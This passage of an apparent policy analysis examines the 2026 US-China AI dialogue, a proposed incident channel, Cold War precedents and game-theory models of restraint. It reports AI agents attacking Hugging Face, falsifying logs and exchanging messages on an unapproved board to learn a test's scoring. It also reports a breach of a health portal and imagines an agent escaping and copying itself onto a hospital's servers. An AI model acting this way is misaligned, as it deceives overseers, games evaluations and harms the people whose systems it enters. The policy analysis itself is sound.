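The first AI dialogue of Trump's second term grew out of those trade contacts. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as saying the dialogue took place during the eighth round of economic and trade talks, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網.

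Diplomats and security officials led the talks in Geneva. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng rank higher and have the attention of their presidents, so their agreements are more likely to become policy. But the arrangement ties AI to trade. If the talks on tariffs and rare earths break down, the same officials will have to decide whether to keep meeting about AI.

Xi visited from 23 to 25 September. Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Each government described the AI agreement in its own words.

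| | White House fact sheet | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or "SI", which it said both sides had agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
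| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The American column follows Berkowitz, and the Chinese column follows *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua. Apart from the name, the two match closely, which suggests that officials had agreed on the substance. The Chinese foreign ministry continued to avoid the American term. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

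The difference in names hardly matters for a general conversation about risks, but it could matter for the incident channel. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but most specialists use it to mean AI far beyond human ability, which nobody has built. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the system involved was not "SI". The two governments could prevent this by listing the kinds of incident that count, but they published no such list in September.

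They also set no starting date for the channel, which is a separate provision from the dialogue, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement. The channel and the dialogue could therefore develop at different speeds, and the channel could in principle continue if the talks lapsed.

Chris McGuire, the former official who wanted the dialogue to aim at constraints on Chinese AI, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He told a panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA. He still thought the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

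### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 10 November, before leaving for China, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. A new American rule on AI chip exports took effect the same day. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The foreign ministry gave no details or timetable for the plan.

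The next day Trump went further, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. During the APEC summit, Trump had said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he means a private arrangement between the two presidents that involves no other country. The remark shows that Trump had become willing to use the word "guardrails", which he had resisted in September. But there is no agreement yet, because the Chinese government has not published anything that corresponds to his claim.

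Bessent was more specific about the military understanding. He told CNBC that the presidents want humans "involved" whenever AI plays a part in a military decision, and that they ruled out letting AI carry out major operations on its own. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is the closest Chinese wording to Bessent's claim and is consistent with it, but it does not mention the armed forces.

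TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. An officer who approves each target and an officer who switches on a system and watches it choose the targets are both "involved". The difference matters because an army that waits for approval may react more slowly than one that does not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on the machine's recommendations unless somebody has clearly defined which decisions humans must make. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement did, but it is weaker because the two governments have not published any agreed wording, so either can later deny what the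 other thinks it promised.

Critics see the summits as a success for China's delaying tactics. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute at a Taiwanese university, as saying that Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". The criticism has some force on trade, because China has made only some of the farm purchases it promised. It is less convincing on AI, where China has made no promise it could be late in keeping. Delay also benefits whichever country is gaining ground, and the United States still leads in AI.

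### The November round and the summit in Miami

The governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. 聯合新聞網 reported that both sides had formally confirmed it for 27 November, and that officials had prepared the agenda, participants and topics through meetings in person and online. The preparations again went through the trade consultation mechanism, so He and Bessent were likely to lead the round. As of 4 December, there was no clear public confirmation that it had taken place and no published result. It may well have happened in private, as the September round did until the commerce ministry mentioned it. But if outsiders cannot confirm that a regular dialogue is meeting, they have little reason to believe it is making progress.

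Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Bessent had mentioned more ambitious topics, such as AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

The two presidents could next meet on 14 and 15 December, when Trump hosts the Group of 20 (G20) leaders in Miami. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that they are due to meet there, for the fourth time in 2026. Trump told Fox News that Xi was coming, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But the Romanian report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) says he told journalists that China would take part in some form and did not say who would represent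 it.

New technologies are a main theme in Miami, along with energy security and deregulation, but trade will probably take up more of the presidents' time because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to build trust. Doing so would delay work on the guardrails.

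### How an incident channel would work

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public statements do not specify who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after an alert. An example can still show what such a channel needs. Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent, a system that acts on computers by itself, and the agent escapes and begins copying itself onto a Chinese hospital's servers.

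Before either government can warn the other about an AI incident, the developer has to notice it and tell its own government. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Developers can be slow to notice. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until then, Washington could not have warned anybody that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent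 danger. A federal official who had to alert Beijing within hours would need a rule that set a shorter deadline and required developers to report to the federal government.

Officials must next decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo suggests a threshold at which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the incident at Hugging Face, an American company, but Chan's probably would not have. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. Triolo's threshold would not cover that breach because it happened in a third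 country. A low threshold would make both governments reveal many small failures, and their staff might stop taking the alerts seriously. If the threshold were high, the governments would not use the channel until an emergency, and their staff would have had no practice with it.

Triolo expects dedicated technical staff to send and receive the messages. They could work in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would have to be on duty at all hours and have authority to send an alert without waiting for a minister's approval. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that both leaders should be told quickly if an incident involved nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

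The other side is more likely to believe the message if it explains how to stop the agent. Suppose that when Beijing finds the agent in the hospital, it sees a 20% chance that the American government sent it deliberately. Suppose also that Washington would send a message after 90% of real accidents and a false message, as cover, after half of all deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, a message that only calls the intrusion an accident lowers Beijing's suspicion from 20% to 12%. A message that also explains how to stop the agent would ruin a deliberate attack, so an attacker would rarely send one. If the chance of a false message after an attack falls from 50% to 10%, Beijing's suspicion drops to about 3%. But the useful details, such as how the agent spreads and which accounts it uses, are the ones a developer would most like to keep secret. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend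 on how well the two sides protect such information.

On the same figures, if Beijing expects a helpful message after 90% of accidents and none arrives, its suspicion rises from 20% to 69%. But Washington might be silent only because the developer had not yet noticed anything. A channel could therefore make a crisis worse if domestic reporting is poor, unless each side knows how little the other's officials may have heard from their own companies.

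Finally, the receiver's staff would have to confirm that the message had arrived, say whether they could see the same agent in their networks, and ask for whatever they needed to remove it. The sender would then report what it had shut down, and both sides would keep the line open until the agent was gone. If criminals launched a deliberate attack, either government could use the same procedure to say it was not responsible and ask for help.

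In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This puts American companies ahead of the two governments, but no Chinese developer is a member, so the agreement does not cover sharing between American and Chinese companies.

### What the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement achieved

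Commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone," which was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct line in June 1963 and had it working by the end of August. They chose text because it gave leaders time to think and reduced translation errors. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages around the clock.

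The hotline was useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that the Soviet Union would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. Both governments wanted to avoid a wider war, and each could easily have misread the other's actions.

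A hotline can do much less when one side intends to do what the other fears. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to Moscow to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for help, and Soviet troops stayed for nine years. Similarly, Washington could use an AI channel to tell Beijing that a runaway agent was an accident, but the channel could not stop either country from racing to build more powerful agents.

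The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went beyond communication and set rules for how American and Soviet forces behaved at sea. Their warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided, and aircraft buzzed ships at mast height. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. It did not limit how many ships either navy could build or where they could sail. Naval officers met every year, largely out of public view, to review the past year's incidents. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones credited the agreement with making serious incidents less frequent.

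The rules were easy to check, since a captain could see when a Soviet destroyer cut across his bow. If one navy broke them, the other could do the same the next day. Both navies also stood to lose ships and sailors for no purpose. Even so, in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because Moscow did not accept that American ships had a right to pass through its coastal waters. The agreement reduced accidents and showing off, but it could not settle a dispute over the right of passage.

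The United States and China have tried to copy this model with less success. A 1998 agreement set up regular talks on safety at sea but laid down no rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The two sides added non-binding written rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015. In October 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American ones in two years, more than in the previous decade. The rules depend on both sides wanting to avoid close encounters, but Beijing objects to American surveillance flights near its coast and has reason to make them uncomfortable.

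Runaway AI agents are more like the accidental collisions, because neither government gains when an agent breaks into a hospital's network. An AI version of the 1972 agreement could therefore begin with rules on dangerous tests, such as keeping agents capable of hacking off the open internet, and a yearly meeting where engineers review what went wrong. But while a captain could see a Soviet destroyer coming, neither government can see inside the other's laboratories, so each would learn of most breaches of the rules only after an agent had escaped.

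## Whether governments look further ahead than companies

The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because the two navies expected to meet again. Fearon (1998) gives a similar example in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Two states may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows that if it shoots one down, it will lose its own.

A long time horizon makes restraint easier, within limits, but it is much less certain that governments have a longer one than companies. The argument that governments should find agreement easier rests on the expectation that the United States and China will still be neighbours on the Pacific in fifty years, whereas an AI company may not exist in ten.

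### When a breach costs more than it gains

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, let T = 5 be the payoff for racing alone, R = 3 the payoff for mutual restraint and P = 1 the payoff for mutual racing. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, uses the same numbers for two building firms that bid for city contracts without knowing whether each contract will be the last. Each firm bids high until the other undercuts it, then bids low forever.

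Two governments could treat AI the same way, each restraining its developers until the other races and then racing for good. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next year's payoff counts against this year's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today. A side that keeps its promise gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A side that breaks it gets T once and P every year after that, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

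R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, restraint is worth at least as much as a breach when the discount factor is 0.5 or higher. At a discount factor of 0.75, restraint is worth 12 and a breach 8, while at 0.25 restraint is worth 4 and a breach 5.3.

The calculation assumes that the other side finds the breach after one year. If it takes k years, the side that cheats receives T in each of those years, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A side with a discount factor of 0.9 would still keep its promise if it expected a breach to go undetected for six years. With a factor of 0.75, it would cheat if it expected to go undetected for three.

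Patience makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to race every year, racing is its best response, however much it values the future. Restraint also requires that the two sides not know when their dealings will end. If both know which year is the last, neither loses anything by racing that year. Neither then has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

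### If somebody might win the race

A government can care a great deal about the future and still doubt that there will be much future cooperation to lose. Suppose it values next year's payoff at 97% of this year's and sees a 10% chance each year that somebody wins the AI race for good, after which restraint no longer matters. Its effective discount factor is 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.87, which is above the 0.5 needed to sustain restraint. If it puts the yearly chance at 60%, the factor falls to 0.97 × 0.40, or about 0.39. Even a government that valued next year as much as this one would reach only 0.40, so it would race too.

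If the race has a 10% chance of ending each year, there is a 65% chance that it will be over within ten years. If the yearly chance is 60%, there is an 84% chance that it will be over within two. When officials expect the race to end can therefore matter more than any difference in how far ahead governments and companies usually plan. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks hold that whoever first reaches something like AGI (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work) wins. An official who believes this and thinks AGI is close has little reason to protect a relationship that winning would make irrelevant, but one who expects AGI in twenty years could still cooperate.

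The prize also adds to the temptation to cheat, and the simple formula leaves this out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each round offers a prize of 4, and the race as a whole offers 100. Safe development takes 1 from a player's payoff and moves the player forward one step, while unsafe development takes nothing and moves the player 1.5 steps, so two unsafe rounds gain a full step on a rival who chooses safe development. Starting with the fifth round, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, which gives a discount factor of 0.8 and an average of nine rounds. In the experiment, falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. A factor of 0.8 would be ample to sustain cooperation in the building firms' game, but a player who is behind in this race must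 also consider the prize of 100.

American agencies have long used discount rates of 3% and 7% a year to weigh the future costs and benefits of regulations. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed the chief executives of large American companies for a 1995 article and found that the companies required an average return of about 12% a year, after inflation, from new investments. A rate of 3% corresponds to a discount factor of 0.97, and 12% to one of 0.89. Neither number is a clean measure of patience, because presidents don't follow cost-benefit guidelines in an election year, and companies ask for a high return partly because investments are risky. The table uses the figures without adjusting them and shows the highest yearly chance of the race being decided at which restraint is still worthwhile.

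| Time before the other side finds a breach | Government (0.97) | Company (0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 48% | 44% |
| 2 years | 27% | 21% |
| 3 years | 18% | 11% |

The government's extra patience makes a difference of between four and seven percentage points, while finding a breach after one year instead of three makes a difference of about thirty. On these numbers, impatient companies that can see into one another's laboratories would keep a promise in conditions where patient governments without that view would break it.

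### How patient the two governments are

States usually outlive companies. The United States has had the same constitution since 1789, and the Communist Party has governed China since 1949. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues found in *The Mortality of Companies* (2015) that about half of publicly traded American companies disappear within ten years, often because another company buys them. But this is only about a 7% chance of disappearing each year, which lowers a company's discount factor only a little.

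Governments also have more to withhold from each other than companies do. The new US-China Board of Trade is to decide on mutual tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times. If one government broke an agreement on AI, the other could withhold the tariff cuts as well as resume the race. OpenAI and Google have no comparable concessions to withdraw from each other.

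Of the two governments, China's has the stronger claim to looking far ahead. Its fifteenth five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030, and a separate AI plan from 2017 set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, with the aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This is evidence that Beijing can pursue a goal for a long time, but a government can plan far ahead and still race to lead in AI. A long-term plan to lead may even make it less willing to stop halfway.

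Beijing also changes policy abruptly. It enforced strict Covid controls for almost three years and dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022. It began a crackdown on its large technology companies in late 2020, but in February 2025 Xi met their founders to encourage them. China's record of keeping long-term promises is mixed. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, it promised to leave Hong Kong's system unchanged for fifty years from 1997. In 2020 it imposed a national security law on the territory, which Britain called a clear breach of the treaty.

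Xi may look further ahead than an American president. He abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and could still be in office when the consequences of breaking an agreement arrive. But he is 73 and has named no successor, so nobody knows how long his promises will outlast him. Since 2023 he has removed two defence ministers and several senior generals, which makes it harder for a foreign government to know who would carry out an agreement on military AI.

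American presidents serve for eight years at most and face congressional elections every two years. Trump's term ends in January 2029. His successor could keep an AI agreement or abandon it, and three earlier American withdrawals from agreements give other governments reason to worry.

| Agreement | What it limited | How long the US stayed in | Why it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, with Moscow | Defences against long-range missiles | 1972 to 2002 | It wanted defences against other countries' missiles |
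| INF Treaty, with Moscow | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988 to 2019 | It accused Russia of a breach and noted that China was free to build such missiles |
| Iran nuclear deal, with Iran and five other powers | Iran's nuclear programme, in return for relief from sanctions | 2015 to 2018 | A new president considered the terms too weak |

The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty is weak evidence of impatience. American officials said that Russia had begun testing a forbidden missile by the late 2000s, and they accused it publicly in 2014. If they were right, the withdrawal was the kind of retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated game, although it came about ten years after the tests began. The Iran case is more worrying for a potential partner, because the United States left that deal even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran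 was complying with its limits.

At least two-thirds of the Senate approved each of the two treaties with Moscow, and each lasted about thirty years, through several changes of president. President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate, and it lasted less than three years. The current understandings with Beijing have even less legal weight than the Iran deal had, and far less detail. A treaty would probably last longer, but a later government may have different aims, as the US government did when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002. By then the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, no longer existed.

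The risk of withdrawal lowers a government's effective discount factor in the same way as the risk that the race ends. If an AI agreement has an even chance of surviving each four-year presidential term, it has a 16% chance of collapsing each year, assuming a constant yearly rate. A government with a discount factor of 0.97 that also sees a 10% yearly chance of the race being decided has an effective discount factor of 0.73. Restraint is still the better choice if the other side would discover a breach within two years, but not if it would take three.

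American AI policy has changed faster than that, sometimes within a single presidency. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. In May he scrapped a Biden rule on worldwide exports of AI chips, days before companies had to comply with it. His administration blocked Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China in April, reversed that decision in July, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip. Several of these changes suited Beijing, as did Trump's shift from reluctance about guardrails in September 2026 to enthusiasm in November. But a Chinese official deciding whether to slow down a laboratory has to guess what American policy will be in two years, and frequent changes make that hard to predict even when they favor China.

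### Whether companies are short-sighted

Managers of listed companies admit to putting short-term results ahead of long-term value. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 American financial executives for a 2005 paper, and 78% said they would give up some long-term value to keep earnings smooth. Anthropic's managers have faced the same temptation since its shares began trading in November.

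Several of the people who run AI companies have more protection than the executives in that survey. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Alphabet, Google's owner, so other shareholders can't remove them over a bad year. Zuckerberg has run his company since 2004, through the terms of four presidents, and at 42 he could easily outlast several more.

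OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the right to choose most of the directors. These arrangements protect managers who want to hold back, but they don't require anyone to. Anthropic already had its trust when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause.

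AI companies can also wait a long time for a return. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and funded it for more than ten years before opening a driverless taxi service to the public. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mainly for computing power. Investors who finance such plans are betting on profits far in the future. But the plans assume continued growth. A company that has promised to pay for eight years of data centres needs the income from new models, so a long investment may leave it less able to pause than a company that plans only one quarter ahead.

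A founder may personally look further ahead than a president, and the Chinese Communist Party may look further ahead than either. I don't expect these differences to determine who restrains AI, because each of them could take a long view and still try to win the AI race.

### A race that one disaster would end for both

The simple repeated game leaves out the shared danger that prompted calls for restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds this danger to the game. Its players are two profit-maximising firms, not states, though Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

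Each firm can change its speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions advance at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays within the level that this safety work has made safe. Beyond that level, a disaster may happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Unless one happens, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, which is smaller than α.

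Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the safety limit. They can pace themselves by advancing at speed g, or they can race. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the risk of racing, expressed as a single average rate, is lower than this, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only stable outcome.

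If the rival is certain to race, a firm that slows to speed g gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When the average risk is higher than that, the firm still does better by slowing down for a while, so mutual racing is no longer stable, but pacing is. Between this level of risk and the lower one, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the assurance problem. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety work therefore makes pacing possible at a much lower level of danger, because firms give up less growth by slowing to the speed of safety work.

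Patience matters less here than in the prisoner's dilemma. It favours pacing if the danger keeps growing as the race goes on, because a patient firm gives more weight to the worse risks ahead. If the danger instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm passes the safety limit, patience makes no difference to either threshold, because each firm sees the other's progress immediately and can respond, so a cheat never gets a year of racing alone. In the earlier formula, this means k is zero, and any positive discount factor to the power of zero is 1.

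Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new models until they deploy them. A firm that cheats can build a lead equal to (1 − g) times the delay. If safety advances at half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months, the lead is worth three months of racing. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough, and the longest delay firms can tolerate depends heavily on the risk. With α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and g at one half, that delay is about seven times as long at a fixed risk of 0.9 as at a fixed risk of 0.6. If the risk is high enough, pacing is stable at any delay, although mutual racing is also stable once progress is hidden. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting progress before deployment.

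A government might find pacing easier than these firms do, because it would count deaths and disorder as well as lost profits. This is a better reason to expect restraint from governments than their supposed patience. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would be less inclined to race if they took such social losses into account.

However, the model fits governments badly in two ways. First, its competition never ends, so a firm that gets ahead earns more but never defeats its rival. Officials who expect a decisive victory would not recognise their situation in it. Second, pacing requires a firm that is ahead to slow down or stop until the other catches up. Lawfare similarly argues that the two countries would probably be better off obtaining the most powerful AI at the same time. For Washington, this would mean giving up the lead that Trump has said he wants to preserve.

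### Why patient parties may take longer to agree

All these calculations assume that the two sides have already agreed on what restraint means. Fearon argues that states have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce them, and that a long time horizon makes the bargaining harder. If an agreement could last thirty years, so could any disadvantage written into it, which gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms.

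For example, suppose a deal would give each side 3 a year instead of 1, and that by refusing to sign for one year a side could get terms worth an extra 0.2 a year. By waiting, it gives up 2. With a discount factor of 0.97, the better terms are worth about 6.5 today, so it waits. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the race will be decided, the better terms are worth only about 1.4, so it signs now. A moderate fear that time is running out can therefore help produce a deal without making it impossible to enforce. Critics who accuse Xi of dragging out the talks may be describing what a patient government would do if it expected better terms later.

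The think tank Chatham House doubts that governments will act in advance. It argues that a durable system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis, once inaction harms politicians more than coordination would. The hotline between Washington and Moscow fits this pattern, since they agreed to it eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not, because the superpowers promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before either had stationed any there. But neither expected much military benefit from such weapons, so they gave up little by promising. Both countries would give up a great deal by slowing frontier AI, and a crisis would make them more willing to do so only if both took it as a warning about AI itself rather than about each other.

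## Whether both governments fear the same dangers

Washington and Beijing have good reasons to fear AI as well as each other. A system that escaped its operators could do damage in either country, regardless of which one built it, and a disease that terrorists designed with AI could spread to both. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece first published on the Forbes website, the major powers are beginning to agree on four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with acquiring biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot predict or control. The two governments share some of these fears, but they agree least about loss of control, which is the main reason given for slowing development.

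### Stopping without an agreement

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, makes the strongest case that shared danger will lead to restraint. He expects each government to act at home before any agreement. In his view, neither government wants to lose its power to a machine, so American leaders will stop a domestic company once they understand that it may build AI nobody can control, and Chinese leaders will do the same. Each country would still be exposed to an accident in the other, so both would then want the same rule everywhere. Tegmark thinks this has not happened yet because industry lobbying has hidden the danger from leaders, much as tobacco companies once hid the dangers of smoking.

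A more common claim is that each country would pause if it could confirm that the other had paused. A government that would stop whatever its rival did needs no agreement, but one that would stop only alongside its rival faces an assurance problem, and needs both an agreement and a way to check it. In the payoff table for that problem, a side whose rival races gets 1 if it races too and 0 if it holds back. Tegmark's argument requires staying out of a dangerous race to have the higher payoff.

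### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate when each claim holds. In their model, two states race or pause in developing superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing one. A state that pauses may still win, with no risk of causing one, so "pausing" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

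Suppose the two states are level, W is 1, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and an average payoff of 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its average payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is less than 0.5 when C is more than about 1.6, so the two states could keep a mutual pause if they thought a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good.

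A state must fear catastrophe far more to pause while its rival races. Pausing cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if C is above 8.9. The table gives both thresholds for the three cases that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, calculated from their formulas for two evenly matched states.

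| Case | C needed to keep a mutual pause | C needed to pause while the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

An agreement matters only between the two thresholds, where the states face an assurance problem.

The two states have different thresholds for pausing if one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, with W at 1 and little uncertainty. Once C passes 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing against a paused leader, so it pauses only when C passes 3.6. If China is the laggard, it has to fear a catastrophe more than twice as much as the United States needs to before both pause.

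These results depend on numbers that nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom see at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. If officials put the risk of racing at 5%, the C needed to keep a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also uses the same C for both governments, although they may disagree about it.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, as well as Biden's executive order on AI, the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. China signed the Bletchley declaration, but most of this evidence concerns Western researchers and governments, and Trump has since revoked Biden's order.

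Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* relies less on fear of accidents to reach a similar conclusion, because a rival could attack, or someone at home could seize power, even if the AI obeyed its makers. But neither danger can influence leaders unless they believe superintelligence is within reach.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which has no formal model, argues that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about keeping AI under control, even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety knowledge requires much less trust than a pause, but it could make racing more attractive, because a government that thinks the risk has fallen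 has less reason to stop.

### The runaway agents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 gave both governments something more concrete to fear than superintelligence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. METR concluded that the attackers were mainly trying to learn how their test's scoring software worked.

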